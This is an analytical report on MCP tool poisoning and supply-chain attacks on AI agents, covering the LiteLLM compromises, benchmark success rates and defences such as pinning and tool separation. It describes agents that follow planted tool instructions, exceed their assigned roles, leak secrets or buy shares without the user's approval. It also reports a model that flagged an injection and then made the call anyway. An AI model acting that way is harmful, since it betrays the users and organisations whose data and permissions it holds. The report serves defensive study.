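A machine that never installs a malicious package is safe from it. In May 2026, attackers published malicious versions of more than 170 packages on npm and two on PyPI, the public Python registry. One of the PyPI packages belonged to the AI company Mistral. The developers of LiteLLM, a package that connects programs to many companies' language models, reported that it was unaffected because it contacts Mistral's service directly and doesn't install Mistral's package.

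A rug pull on a remote MCP server needs no installation at all, and a single edit can reach every customer of the server.

### A map of reach

A defender can draw these connections as a directed graph, which is a map of points joined by arrows. Each point is a system or a resource, such as an agent, a mailbox or a folder. An arrow runs from one point to another if control of the first gives some control of the second, through either a permission or a stored credential. The reach of a poisoned tool is every point that somebody can get to by following any number of arrows from it.

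Suppose a small publisher connects an agent to a mail tool and a document store, and gives it a token for the code-hosting service where the publisher keeps its website. With broad permissions, the agent can open four mailboxes, all 40 folders in the document store and all 12 code repositories. One of those folders contains a key to the publisher's backup service, which holds 20 backups. With narrow permissions, the agent can open only the mailbox of the employee using it, the two folders for the current project and the website's repository.

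| Resources exposed | Broad permissions | Narrow permissions |
|---|---|---|
| Mailboxes | 4 | 1 |
| Document folders | 40 | 2 |
| Code repositories | 12 | 1 |
| Backups, through the key in a folder | 20 | 0 |
| Total | 76 | 4 |

The agent can reach the backups, even though nobody gave it access to them, because it can read the folder where somebody left the key. That folder is not one of the two project folders, so under narrow permissions the agent can no longer reach the backups.

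The publisher can also use the map to decide what to fix first. Narrowing the mail permission alone would reduce the total from 76 to 73, and narrowing the code-hosting token alone would reduce it to 65. Narrowing access to the document store alone would reduce it to 18, because that would remove 38 folders and the only path to the 20 backups. If the publisher changed no permissions but moved the key somewhere the agent couldn't read it, the total would be 56.

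These totals are for a poisoned description. If the attacker has poisoned only the code of a mail tool that runs on its vendor's computers, the attacker can reach four mailboxes under the broad permissions and one under the narrow ones. Both counts assume the messages contain nothing that opens another account.

The count is a worst case for the arrows on the map because it assumes that every one of them works, while in practice models sometimes refuse a planted instruction and stolen keys have sometimes expired. It can still be too low, because companies forget where they have left keys and the map then omits what those keys can reach. It also counts a folder of lunch menus the same as the payroll folder, and reading a file the same as deleting it. A defender would probably check the payroll folder first regardless of the totals, and would want separate counts for sensitive and ordinary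 files and for reading and deleting.

### The TeamPCP campaign

The most complete public example of a compromise spreading through credentials and updates is a March 2026 campaign by a group known as TeamPCP. The attackers used malicious code, not poisoned tool descriptions.

Datadog's *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) traces the campaign to March 19, when the attackers compromised Trivy, a security scanner for software. A self-spreading program then appeared on npm. On March 23 the attackers compromised KICS, another security scanner, made by Checkmarx. They published two malicious versions of LiteLLM on March 24 and two of a package from the communications company Telnyx on March 27.

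The compromise passed from Trivy to LiteLLM because LiteLLM's developers ran the scanner in their CI/CD pipeline, the automated system that tests and releases their software. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says the developers believe the attack began this way, and PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) also attributes it to a token exposed through Trivy. The attackers used that access to upload their own versions of LiteLLM directly to PyPI. The source code on GitHub did not contain their changes, so customers could not have detected the attack by reading it.

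The role of the Checkmarx tools is less certain. Akamai (2026) reports that the attackers "appear to have used" credentials from earlier attacks to get into Checkmarx's KICS. But LiteLLM's developers trace their compromise to Trivy, so although the attackers hit Trivy, then Checkmarx, then LiteLLM, they did not necessarily use each compromise to reach the next victim.

The malicious code searched for SSH keys, cloud credentials, database passwords and other secrets, and sent them to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's own. According to *The LiteLLM PyPI Attack* (2026), a technical post-mortem, the first bad version did this only when a program loaded LiteLLM. The second came out thirteen minutes later and ran whenever any Python program started on the machine. LiteLLM was a particularly good target because people use it to manage their keys for many AI services.

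According to PyPI, a campaign like this sustains itself because some of the stolen credentials let the thieves publish more malicious packages, which collect more credentials. The cycle continues as long as it produces usable credentials. It combines two of the three routes.

### The plugin in Cursor

The attack came to light partly because of an MCP tool. According to the post-mortem, a developer at FutureSearch was using Cursor and installed an MCP plugin that brought in LiteLLM as a transitive dependency. A bug made the malware start copies of itself until the computer ran out of memory and crashed.

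The developer had not chosen LiteLLM, and the plugin's author had not necessarily done anything wrong. The plugin had in effect become a poisoned tool in the broad sense, but its description and its own code had not changed, so anyone who reviewed only the plugin would have approved it.

Users might have noticed the attack even without the bug, although the post-mortem claims it would have been completely silent. PyPI received 13 reports from concerned users, the first 1 hour and 19 minutes after the upload, but it doesn't specify how many of those users had noticed a crash.

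Installations pinned to an older version of LiteLLM, including its official Docker image, were not at risk. PyPI estimated that 40% to 50% of all installations were fetching whatever version was newest.

### Disputed figures

Published accounts disagree about how long the bad versions were available. LiteLLM's developers put it at about 40 minutes, a figure the company's chief executive and chief technology officer repeat in *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026). PyPI measured 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* (2026) gives about three hours.

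PyPI's figure of 2 hours and 32 minutes is the most believable, because PyPI imposed the quarantine and its download count is very hard to reconcile with 40 minutes. PyPI estimates that people normally install LiteLLM about 1,700 times a minute, or 68,000 times in 40 minutes, but it counted more than 119,000 downloads of the bad versions alone. Over 2 hours and 32 minutes, the normal rate would give about 258,000 installations. The 119,000 downloads are 46% of that, in line with the estimate that nearly half of installations fetched the newest version.

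LiteLLM is more cautious in its advice than in its estimate. It tells anyone who installed the package between 10:39 and 16:00 UTC to check for the bad versions.

The number of victims is much less certain, because one automated system can download a package hundreds of times, and some of the machines involved exist for only a few minutes and hold no secrets. Codekeeper's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack Exposed 2,500+ Organizations* (2026) relays figures from the security company CloudSEK of more than 2,500 organisations and 434,000 CI/CD pipelines. CloudSEK calls this "reconstructed exposure" and does not claim that any particular organisation suffered a breach. If PyPI's count is roughly right, more than 300,000 of those pipelines can't have downloaded a bad version directly from PyPI, although a company's private copy of the registry can supply many pipelines from one download.

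The harm may have continued after March. Akamai reports that the ransomware group Vect announced a partnership with TeamPCP, which makes the stolen credentials more dangerous to any organisation that has not replaced them.

### The October release

Attackers published another malicious version of LiteLLM on October 21, 2026. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026) traces it to a master key committed to a public code repository in May, which led to the theft of three GitHub tokens. According to *LiteLLM Compromised in Fresh Supply Chain Attack* (Arghire, 2026), the attackers used stolen tokens both to push the malicious release and to approve it. Requiring approval for each release offers little protection when the same attacker can push and approve it.

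In March the attackers had bypassed LiteLLM's release pipeline, so the malicious versions on PyPI had no matching release on GitHub, which was a useful warning sign. In October, despite the developers' security work since March, their own pipeline built, signed and published the malicious version. A customer who checked the signature would have found it genuine, because it identified the pipeline that produced the software but not who was controlling it.

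Docker users were also affected this time. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* that the malicious version was on PyPI for an hour and 44 minutes, and that several Docker tags, including "latest", pointed to infected images for almost an hour longer. As in March, the malware looked for SSH keys and cloud credentials. It also looked for tokens for AI developer tools and the model providers' keys in LiteLLM's database.

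Wang's account begins with a different leak from the one in March, and a shared victim is not evidence that TeamPCP was responsible for both. But in both cases, a credential left in one place gave access to another, and an update then spread the compromise to other people's machines.

### From one agent to another

At some companies, one agent plans a task and others carry out parts of it. The output of one agent becomes the input of another, so a poisoned tool connected only to the first agent may affect the second agent's tools.

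One way a compromise can spread is through what the NSA calls "unverified task propagation", where MCP servers or agents pass on a task without properly checking its origin, intended scope or purpose. The results can include leaks of sensitive context and accidental use of unrelated tools downstream.

Suppose a scheduling agent sends a booking agent a request to reserve a room for 40 people. The booking agent can identify the sender but may be unable to determine whether an employee wanted the room or whether the number came from a poisoned calendar tool. If it trusts the scheduling agent, it makes the booking with its own permissions, becoming another confused deputy one step further from the attacker. In May 2026, when the NSA published its guidance, MCP components had no way to exchange role-based permissions when they first connected, which made permission limits difficult to verify.

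For the compromise to spread from one agent to another, the second agent must act on the first one's output and have access that the first one lacks. The poisoned tool can then reach everything the second agent can open.

Tools that share a name, which misled Cursor, are a risk here too. The NSA reports that many MCP clients cannot reliably tell such tools apart, so data or responses from an outside server can override the legitimate tool. It cites *Mind Your Server* (Zhao and colleagues, 2025), a study of "parasitic toolchain" attacks, for this finding. An agent that receives a task along with a tool's name could easily run the wrong tool.

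PECB Insights describes a demonstration in which a malicious remote agent, over several turns of conversation, got a financial assistant to disclose its configuration and chat history and to buy shares without the user's knowledge or approval. The remote agent could adapt its messages to the assistant's replies, which the fixed text of a tool description can't do. An ordinary chat interface would not have shown the user any of these exchanges.

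The one set of measurements comes from Nandy (2026), *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, which tested 14 kinds of attack on a system of six agents. Four of the agents overstepped their permitted role in at least one way, even though their instructions contained safeguards. Instructions planted in tool outputs succeeded in 43% of attempts, compared with 31.2% across all attacks. Four defences used together reduced the overall rate to 4.2%.

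One of these defences, having agents sign their messages and record where content came from, directly addresses unverified tasks and reduced injection from one agent to another by 91%. Restricting each agent to the tools its role required stopped attackers from gaining any extra permissions. Both results come from a single system that Nandy built to represent real ones, and a company whose agents share more tools could see quite different rates.

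### Is "protocol pivoting" new?

Agents can use one protocol for tools and another for talking to each other. *Protocol Pivoting* (2026), a preprint published in May by the independent researcher Syed Anas Mohiuddin, argues that this creates "a new attack class". Its examples combine MCP with Agent-to-Agent (A2A), a protocol from Google that lets one agent delegate work to another. An attacker gets influence through one protocol, then exploits the trust between the two to gain abilities available only through the other.

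The argument for treating cross-protocol attacks as new is that the designers of each protocol assumed it would operate alone. An MCP server may correctly check the call it receives, and an A2A agent may correctly check which agent is delegating the task, without either checking whether the task began with a planted instruction. A defence that covers only one protocol would miss the attack's move from one protocol to the other.

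The alternative view is that this is a familiar attack in a new setting. The attacker starts with prompt injection and then exploits one agent's trust in another, which is a confused deputy problem. Nandy describes very similar movement between agents, including attacks that work back up to the agent in charge, and classifies all of it as prompt injection, with no separate category. The NSA's guidance, also from May, describes prompt injections that cascade through chains of agents and tools.

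Mohiuddin's later wording is more modest. In June, *Security Considerations for Model Context Protocol (MCP) Implementations in AI Agent Systems* (Syed, 2026) called protocol pivoting a "lateral-movement pattern", using an old security term for an intruder's progress from one system to the next. The document acknowledges earlier work on pivoting within a shared MCP context, claims only pivoting between protocols as its own subject, and leaves that as "an area for further analysis". It was an individual draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, a standards body. It had no formal standing and expired on December 3, 2026.

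The argument resumed in October over different evidence. Stanciuc (2026), in *Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw*, reports that five organisations fixed server-side request forgery in their MCP servers after Mohiuddin notified them. They were Google, JPMorgan, the database company Weaviate, the French government's digital directorate and the Indonesian city of Tangerang. The flaw arises when a server accepts a web address from an agent and contacts it without checking where it leads, so whoever steers the agent can make the server contact a company's internal systems. Google's flaw was rated 8.0 out of 10 for severity.

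Mohiuddin predicted in May that teams with no shared code or owner would make this mistake, and he sees the five fixes as confirming that the problem is structural. The fixes do show that the mistake recurs. JPMorgan adapted its server from an Amazon project that never fetched addresses supplied by the caller, so JPMorgan's developers apparently added the flaw.

But web developers were making this mistake long before AI agents existed, so it isn't very surprising that MCP developers make it too. The flaw also lets an attacker reach an internal web service from an MCP server, but this doesn't require a second agent protocol. The five fixes are therefore good evidence that MCP servers often trust addresses they should check, but weak evidence for a new class of attack between protocols.

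Calling a combination of prompt injection and misplaced trust "new" seems too strong, but the warning against checking each protocol separately is sound. A company that maps only its MCP connections would miss every connection that runs through A2A, and its count of exposed resources would leave out everything the agents on those connections can open.

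## How often does poisoning work, and how much harm is documented?

A map of what a poisoned tool can reach shows the worst case, in which the model follows the tool's malicious instructions every time. Researchers measure how often an attack works by its attack success rate, the share of usable test runs in which the attack worked. If a poisoned tool misleads an agent in 30 of 100 usable runs, the rate is 30%.

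The success rate depends heavily on what researchers count as success. They may count an attack as successful when the model writes the call the attacker wants, when the software runs that call, or when data reaches a test server standing in for the attacker's. A real organisation would lose data only if someone had also installed the tool, the agent had access to something worth stealing, and no person or filter stopped the call. Researchers set up most of these conditions in advance in the laboratory, so a 30% success rate doesn't mean that 30% of organisations would lose data.

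### The 2025 benchmark

*MCPTox* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, August 2025) is a large benchmark for poisoned tool descriptions. It uses 45 real MCP servers with 353 tools and has 1,348 test cases, each pairing an ordinary request with a poisoned description. An attack succeeded if the model called one of the legitimate tools to carry out the instructions in the poisoned description. The researchers recorded the calls that the model wrote, not any resulting harm.

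The average success rate was 36.5%. The highest was 72.8%, for OpenAI's o1-mini, and the lowest was 5.1%. The researchers tested 16 models, four of them both with and without step-by-step reasoning, though people usually describe this as a test of 20 models.

The most successful attacks altered the inputs of a call the user had requested, as in Invariant Labs' redirected-email experiment. They worked 46.7% of the time. Models rarely refused. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused most often, in less than 3% of cases. Most failed attacks didn't work because the model ignored the attacker's instruction.

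In 18.9% of the failures, the model called the poisoned tool itself. Wang and colleagues didn't count these calls as successes because they were testing attacks in which the poisoned tool never runs. In practice, such a call could also give the attacker data, so their method may understate the danger in some cases, though it may overstate it in others.

They also found that more capable models were often easier to mislead. Turning on reasoning raised the rate for Qwen3-8B, a small model, from 14.0% to 41.8%. Later tests don't show such a simple pattern.

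### Models tested in July 2026

*MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (Shaikh and Montaruli, 2026) tested 18 models with 45 attacks in July 2026. Each agent had ordinary tools for reading files and sending web requests, a connection to a second, malicious server, and a fake secret in its working folder. The attacks succeeded in 2,113 of the 9,215 runs that produced a verdict (22.9%).

That average says little about any particular model, as this selection of their results shows.

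| Model | Successful attacks | Scored runs | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 2 | 465 | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8 | 530 | 1.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10 | 527 | 1.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 44 | 354 | 12.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77 | 530 | 14.5% |
| GLM-5 | 129 | 530 | 24.3% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 233 | 533 | 43.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 233 | 529 | 44.0% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 245 | 493 | 49.7% |

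A different selection of models could easily have produced an average of 10% or 40%. The 0.4% figure for Claude Fable 5 excludes runs that the provider's content filter blocked before the model answered. Counting all of those runs as successful attacks would raise it to 13.5%, but a blocked run doesn't leak anything, so 0.4% is the fairer figure.

Refusals have become much more common in some models. Claude Opus 4.8 explicitly refused in 223 of its 530 runs (42%), citing the poisoned description. But in four of its ten failures, Claude Sonnet 5 identified the text as a prompt injection and then made the call anyway.

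Newer models are not always safer. Mistral Large 2 had a rate of 21.6%, about half that of its successor. The attacks were based on published techniques, and a model may have seen similar examples in training, so a low score is weaker evidence of how it would handle an unpublished attack.

*MCP Pitfall Lab* (2026), a narrower study, reports a 22.6% success rate for tool poisoning over 860 runs. That is almost the same as Shaikh and Montaruli's average, but the match is probably a coincidence, since *MCP Pitfall Lab* tested only four older models from OpenAI's GPT-4 series.

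*WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (2026) tests attacks on WebMCP, which lets web pages offer tools to an agent. It compares two older models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with the newer GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Some attacks that relied on the wording of a tool's description worked less often against the newer models, with average success rates 13 to 18 percentage points lower in three of the tests. Attacks on the way tools register still succeeded 94% to 100% of the time, so a better model alone is unlikely to stop them.

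### How often did the secret get out?

Shaikh and Montaruli ran a web server in place of the attacker's, which let them check what arrived. They sorted the 2,113 successes by the strongest evidence for each.

| Strongest evidence | Runs | Share of all scored runs |
|---|---|---|
| The agent made a call the attacker wanted, but nothing reached the test server | 1,371 | 14.9% |
| A request reached the test server without the secret | 487 | 5.3% |
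| A request reached the test server with the secret | 255 | 2.8% |

The 2.8% figure may understate how often a real attack would leak the secret. In 1,067 runs from the first row, the agent called a tool on the malicious server, which recorded the call and returned a dummy answer without contacting the test server. In a real attack, the attacker would already have any data in such a call. Some of these calls may not have contained the secret, so a real attacker would have obtained it in somewhere between 2.8% and 22.9% of runs.

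### Do agent frameworks make a difference?

The same study compared 11 frameworks, which are software libraries that developers use to build agents. Its baseline connected to the model through OpenAI's programming interface without a framework. Attacks succeeded in 25.3% of runs on the baseline and in 23.4% to 26.1% on eight of the frameworks. None of the 11 deliberately checked tool descriptions for malicious instructions.

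Three frameworks stood out, though none because of a deliberate defence. The rate was 34.4% for smolagents, which presents tools to the model as program code. Pydantic AI's was 16.6%, largely because it rejects two tools with the same name, and 14 of the 45 attacks reused a legitimate tool's name. (For five other frameworks, the researchers' own test software kept the malicious version when names collided, which helped the attacker.)

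AG2 had the lowest rate, 4.6%, because it rarely completed the outgoing call that an attack needed. Shaikh and Montaruli didn't measure how well the agents did ordinary tasks with clean tools, so it's unclear whether AG2 would also fail to complete calls that its user wanted.

Li and Gao's 2025 comparison of hosts also found that resistance came mostly from the model. The framework can still matter for a particular model. Llama 4 Maverick's rate varied by 36.5 percentage points across the baseline and those eight frameworks, although their overall averages were close.

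### Does MCP itself add risk?

All these tests used MCP or something like it, so they can't show whether the protocol itself increases the risk. In *Breaking the Protocol*, Maloyan and Namiot (2026) tried to isolate its effect by comparing MCP servers with a baseline that connected the same tools directly to the model, across 847 attack scenarios.

| Attack | Direct connection | MCP | Difference in percentage points |
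|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions in data from a server | 31.2% | 47.8% | 16.6 |
| Manipulated tool responses | 28.4% | 52.1% | 23.7 |
| Spread from one server to another | 19.7% | 61.3% | 41.6 |
| Overall | 26.4% | 52.8% | 26.4 |

The overall rate doubled. The paper's summary reports increases of 23% to 41%, but these are percentage points, and the smallest increase in its results is 16.6 points, not 23.

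Maloyan and Namiot attribute the increase to a lack of isolation between servers, since the model receives every server's output in one context without reliable labels of its source. This explanation seems incomplete, because a model with directly connected tools normally receives all their output in one context too, and the researchers used the same tools and malicious text in both conditions. Their MCP results were only 7 to 15 points higher than published scores from earlier benchmarks.

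The paper tested three models from 2024: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B. The attacks came through returned data and requests from servers, not poisoned descriptions. The paper is reasonable evidence that the way tools are connected can matter, but it doesn't establish that MCP doubles the risk for a current agent.

### The 78.3% figure

Several articles report that attacks succeed 78.3% of the time when an agent has five MCP servers, and credit the finding to Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks. One is Dhamsania's *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times*, published on VentureBeat in November 2026. It links to *OWASP MCP Top 10*, a guide by the security vendor Cycode that credits Unit 42 without naming a publication. Stocks's *OWASP Just Published an MCP Top 10. Here's What It Means*, which promotes an MCP security product, gave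 the same attribution in March 2026.

The number appears in Maloyan and Namiot's January paper. They varied how many servers were connected to the agent, and the attacker always controlled one. The success rate rose from 47.8% with one server to 58.4% with two, 67.1% with three and 78.3% with five. Stocks's wording is close to theirs, and their paper is the earliest known source.

Palo Alto Networks Unit 42's research on MCP consists of three demonstrations in one coding assistant and gives no success rate. In the demonstrations, a malicious server used up the user's model allowance, changed how the assistant answered later questions, and got it to write a file without the user noticing.

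Dhamsania's article omits that one of the five servers in the experiment was already malicious, and this omission matters more than the wrong credit. The article says that connecting five servers "produced" the 78.3% rate, which a reader could easily take as the risk of connecting any five. Practical DevSecOps makes a similar mistake in a list of MCP statistics. It gives a 72.4% rate of spread from the same experiment "when multiple MCP servers are compromised", but only one was compromised at the start.

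### How many public servers are poisoned?

The success rate matters only if a user connects to a poisoned server, and nobody has a reliable count of such servers. Practical DevSecOps cites a 2025 study by Hasan and colleagues in which about 5.5% of 1,899 servers showed tool poisoning.

A scanner can flag a harmless description. Shaikh and Montaruli built a simple scanner and ran it on 125 harmless tool descriptions from public servers. It flagged nine of them (7.2%), six because they mentioned another tool on the same server. Their scanner differs from the one behind the 5.5% result, and they counted descriptions instead of servers, but a similar rate of false alarms could account for every server in that result. The percentage can't be treated as a count of attacks until someone has read the flagged descriptions.

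Larger percentages usually measure something other than tool poisoning. Practical DevSecOps also cites an AgentSeal scan that found security issues of any kind in 66% of 1,808 servers. Trend Micro's *Hunt Them All* covers 19,000 servers, but it looks for vulnerabilities in their code. *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes a dataset of such vulnerabilities and treats tool poisoning as a distinct class of attack.

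Remote servers are especially hard to survey. In *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem*, Sohail (2026) tried to contact 179 servers listed in two public registries and reached 76. Of these, 63 required authentication before they would show their tools, and six failed to connect properly. The scanner found nothing malicious in the remaining seven.

Seven clean servers provide almost no evidence about the rest. If one server in twenty were poisoned, a random sample of seven would be clean about 70% of the time. Requiring authentication is normally good security, but it prevents outsiders from checking tool descriptions.

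### What registries let in

OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains*, published in April 2026, reports that nine of 11 MCP registries accepted a proof-of-concept submission. OX Security's *The MCP Supply Chain Risk* adds that the nine accepted it without review and that only GitHub's managed registry blocked it. Neither account explains what happened at the remaining registry.

The test is good evidence that an attacker could list a malicious server in most of these registries. It doesn't measure how many attackers have done so or how many people would install such a server. SoftwareSeni described the finding as nine of 11 registries having "contained poisoned or malicious entries", which makes a security company's test sound like a widespread attack.

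At least one criminal operation, called SmartLoader, has submitted a malicious MCP server to a legitimate registry. UpGuard describes how the attackers copied a server for the Oura Ring, a health tracker, and added malware. They spent three months building five fake GitHub accounts to make the project look active before submitting it. Straiker, another security company, documented the case in February 2026.

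### The arithmetic of adding servers

Each extra server is another chance to connect to a malicious one. Suppose every server has a 1% chance of being malicious, independently of the others. One server is then safe with probability 0.99, and *n* servers are all safe with probability 0.99 multiplied by itself *n* times. The chance that at least one is malicious is:

1 − 0.99ⁿ

For five servers this is 1 − 0.951, or about 4.9%. For twenty it is 1 − 0.818, or about 18.2%. The 1% is assumed for the example, not estimated from a survey.

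Under the same assumption, an agent with five servers would have about a 4.9% chance of including a malicious one. The attack would then succeed 78.3% of the time, so the overall chance of a successful attack would be about 3.8%.

The servers' risks are probably not independent, since several servers may share a publisher, package or hosting platform. In an extreme case, all twenty depend on one package that has a 1% chance of being malicious and is the only source of risk. The chance of having at least one malicious server is then 1% instead of 18.2%, but if it happens, all twenty are malicious. The LiteLLM attacks showed how a shared package can create this risk.

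The chance also differs between servers and changes over time. A server from an established company is probably safer than one that a stranger uploaded yesterday, although the company may later lose control of its publishing account. Someone who chooses one server carelessly will probably choose others carelessly too.

When Shaikh and Montaruli repeated their whole experiment, 93.5% of the individual tests gave the same result. An attack that fails against a model once will probably fail against it again, while one that succeeds may do so repeatedly. The risk therefore can't simply be multiplied by the number of times an agent runs. A 2% chance of success per attempt would give about a 64% chance of at least one success in 50 attempts only if the attempts were independent.

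### Incidents, demonstrations and scenarios

The table sorts the main cases by how strong the evidence is that they happened outside a test. "Confirmed incident" means that a real attacker acted, even if somebody stopped the attack. A "demonstration" worked in a researcher's own setup, and a "scenario" describes an attack without a named victim or a published test.

| Case | Type of evidence | What the attacker altered or exploited | Systems reached |
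|---|---|---|---|
| Fake Postmark server, 2025 | Confirmed incident | Tool code | Outgoing email |
| Fake Oura Ring server, 2026 | Confirmed incident | Tool code | A public registry |
| LiteLLM, March 2026 | Confirmed incident | Package code | Release system, users' machines and credentials |
| LiteLLM, October 2026 | Confirmed incident | Package code | Release system, package registry and Docker images |
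| Vercel, 2026 | Confirmed incident | Stolen vendor tokens | Google Workspace account, internal systems, customers' secrets |
| File in the Downloads folder, 2026 | Confirmed incident, blocked | Agent instruction file | None beyond the agent |
| Invariant Labs' arithmetic tool | Demonstration | Tool description | Configuration file and SSH key |
| Invariant Labs' redirected email | Demonstration | Tool description | Email |
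| Invariant Labs' WhatsApp attack | Demonstration | Tool description | WhatsApp messages |
| Invariant Labs' GitHub attack | Demonstration | Text in a public issue | Private repositories |
| Unit 42's coding assistant | Demonstration | Requests from a malicious server | Conversation and local files |
| OX Security's registry test | Demonstration | Registry submission | Nine registries |
| Cursor's approval flaw | Demonstration | Shared configuration file | A colleague's computer |
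| Git server, mcp-remote and MCP Inspector | Demonstration | Software flaws | Local files and computers |
| Financial assistant | Demonstration | Messages from a malicious agent | Chat history and share purchases |
| Microsoft's invoice agent | Scenario | Tool description | Company invoices |
| Protocol pivoting | Scenario | Trust between two protocols | Other agents and their tools |

None of the confirmed incidents in the table depended on a poisoned tool description. The attackers used malicious code, stolen tokens or, in the blocked case, an instruction file. Every case with a poisoned description is a demonstration or a scenario, although Microsoft says it observed the techniques behind its invoice scenario in 2026. Researchers have measured attacks through poisoned descriptions most carefully, but these attacks have the least published evidence of real harm.

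The amount of harm is uncertain even in the confirmed cases, because nobody has published a full count of victims for the fake Postmark server, LiteLLM or Vercel.

### What may be missing from the record

Some attacks probably go unreported. A poisoned description can work through a legitimate tool and leave only that tool's name in the log. The operator of a remote server can restore the original description afterwards, so an investigator may find nothing wrong with it. A company that discovers a theft may prefer to handle it privately. These reasons don't establish how many attacks go unreported, and a lack of reports isn't evidence that there are many.

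Most of the published evidence comes from companies that sell security products. In its report on MCP, OX Security advertises its own protections against the flaw it describes. The report's headline figure of "up to 200K servers" measures possible exposure to takeover, not actual attacks. Shaikh and Montaruli work for Dynatrace, which sells software for monitoring computer systems. Researchers also have more reason to publish a demonstration that worked than one that failed.

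Koi sells security software, but anyone with a copy of the fake Postmark server package could confirm the backdoor Koi found in it. Shaikh and Montaruli released their test software so that others can repeat the measurements. Forever Security's estimate of how many customers are exposed is harder to assess because only the company has the data.

Companies whose products are involved have the opposite incentive, and LiteLLM's developers gave the shortest published estimate of how long the malicious March versions were available.

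## Which controls limit the damage, and who must apply them?

In May 2026, six cybersecurity agencies from five countries, including the Australian Cyber Security Centre, published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. The guidance gives the example of a company that grants a purchasing agent broad access to its finance systems, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a low-risk tool that the agent uses, then exploits the agent's permissions to change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because the agent's own account made the changes.

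A company could interrupt such an attack at five points, and the guidance advises against relying on a single mechanism. The table roughly matches these points to nine of the ten risks in OWASP's MCP Top 10. The tenth, poor logging, affects whether anyone notices an attack.

| Where the control acts | Examples | Related OWASP risks |
|---|---|---|
| Entry of a tool | Approved lists, review, signing | Supply-chain attacks, shadow servers |
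| Change after approval | Pinning, fresh consent | Tool poisoning, supply-chain attacks |
| Influence between tools | Separate contexts, data-flow rules | Prompt injection, over-sharing of context |
| Action | Narrow permissions, human approval | Scope creep, command injection, weak authorization |
| Exit of data | Outgoing filters | Exposed tokens and secrets |

The joint guidance also includes a broader restriction that organisations should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Microsoft's invoice agent would not qualify, whatever tools it had. The restriction is effective, but it rules out much of the work companies want agents to do.

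### Keeping bad tools out

An approved list limits agents to tools that somebody has checked. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners recommend listing versions as well as tools, and rechecking them regularly. Microsoft recommends one list for the whole company and a named owner for each outside server. It also advises reviewers to read the tool descriptions instead of relying on the names.

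The NSA recommends choosing MCP servers that are actively supported, because many popular ones no longer have active maintainers. It also recommends applying the company's strictest code review to the chosen servers and offering the approved ones through an internal registry.

An approval list doesn't cover servers that nobody submitted for approval, which OWASP calls "shadow" servers. Developers often set them up for an experiment or for convenience, and may leave the default passwords in place. A slow approval process probably makes shadow servers more common, since a developer who needs a tool today can install one in a minute. The NSA recommends scanning the company's network for unauthorised servers, but a scan can miss a local server that exchanges text directly with its host, because that server doesn't listen on the network.

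A digital signature can show who published a tool and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the publisher is honest or still controls its own systems. The malicious LiteLLM release in October, for example, had a genuine signature. The NSA also recommends signing individual MCP messages and giving them expiry times, so that an attacker can't alter them in transit or replay old ones. These measures don't help against a poisoned server, because its operator can sign a malicious description too.

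Even a careful check before a tool is approved covers only the tool as it was at the time. In Microsoft's invoice scenario, the outside server was on the approved list, and the attack began with the server's next update.

### Pinning what the user approved

Invariant Labs recommended pinning as a defence against rug pulls. When a user approves a tool, the host calculates a hash of its description, a short code that changes if anyone edits the text. The host recalculates the hash each time the server sends its tool list. If the hash has changed, the host can withhold the tool, show the user what changed and ask for fresh consent. In the WhatsApp demonstration, this check would have caught the second description before it reached the model.

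Pinning doesn't help if the description was malicious when the user approved it, because the host then treats the malicious text as the correct version.

A hash of the description also doesn't reveal changes to the code. According to Koi, the fake Postmark server's developer added one line in version 1.0.16 and changed nothing else, so the hash would have stayed the same. Users of a local server can pin the whole package to an exact version, which would have kept that line out. Users of a remote server never receive its code, so they can't check it for changes.

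Pinned code can still turn malicious if its author planned the attack from the start. *MCP-DPT* (Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that behaves well during review but changes its behaviour after a certain time or under certain conditions. The code itself stays the same, so there is no new version for the host to detect.

Pinning a package also keeps its old bugs. Anyone who pinned a vulnerable version of the mcp-remote connector would have missed the fix. Asking users to approve a tool again whenever its description changes takes up their attention, often for no security benefit, because developers often reword descriptions for harmless reasons.

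For critical agents, Microsoft recommends reviewing a changed tool description as strictly as a change to the system prompt, the standing instructions that an agent's owner writes. The comparison is a good one because the model reads both as part of its working context. Limiting the review to critical agents keeps the workload down. Microsoft also sells a filter, Prompt Shields, that can look for commands in descriptions. Such a filter can raise false alarms, as Shaikh and Montaruli's scanner did, because legitimate descriptions also contain some commands.

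### Separating tools

Invariant Labs could redirect emails because the arithmetic tool's description was in the same context as the mail tool. A company can prevent this by giving the two tools to separate agents. The joint guidance recommends separate agents for different functions, with strict controls on what the agents pass to each other. The NSA suggests grouping tools by the sensitivity of their data, so that a weather tool never shares a group with one that opens health records.

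Separating agents' access makes them less useful. An agent that can open the calendar but not the mailbox can't arrange a meeting by email. If a second agent sends the email, messages between the two agents can carry planted instructions. The NSA therefore recommends treating the output of every tool, even a vetted one, as untrusted input to the next step.

Data-flow rules are less drastic, because they let tools share a context but block dangerous combinations. Whether a tool that searches email is dangerous, for example, may depend on which other tools are available in the session. Model Context Protocol (2026) describes a version based on Willison's "lethal trifecta". Once the agent has read untrusted content, the host marks the session as "tainted". It then either blocks any action that could send data out or asks the user before allowing it.

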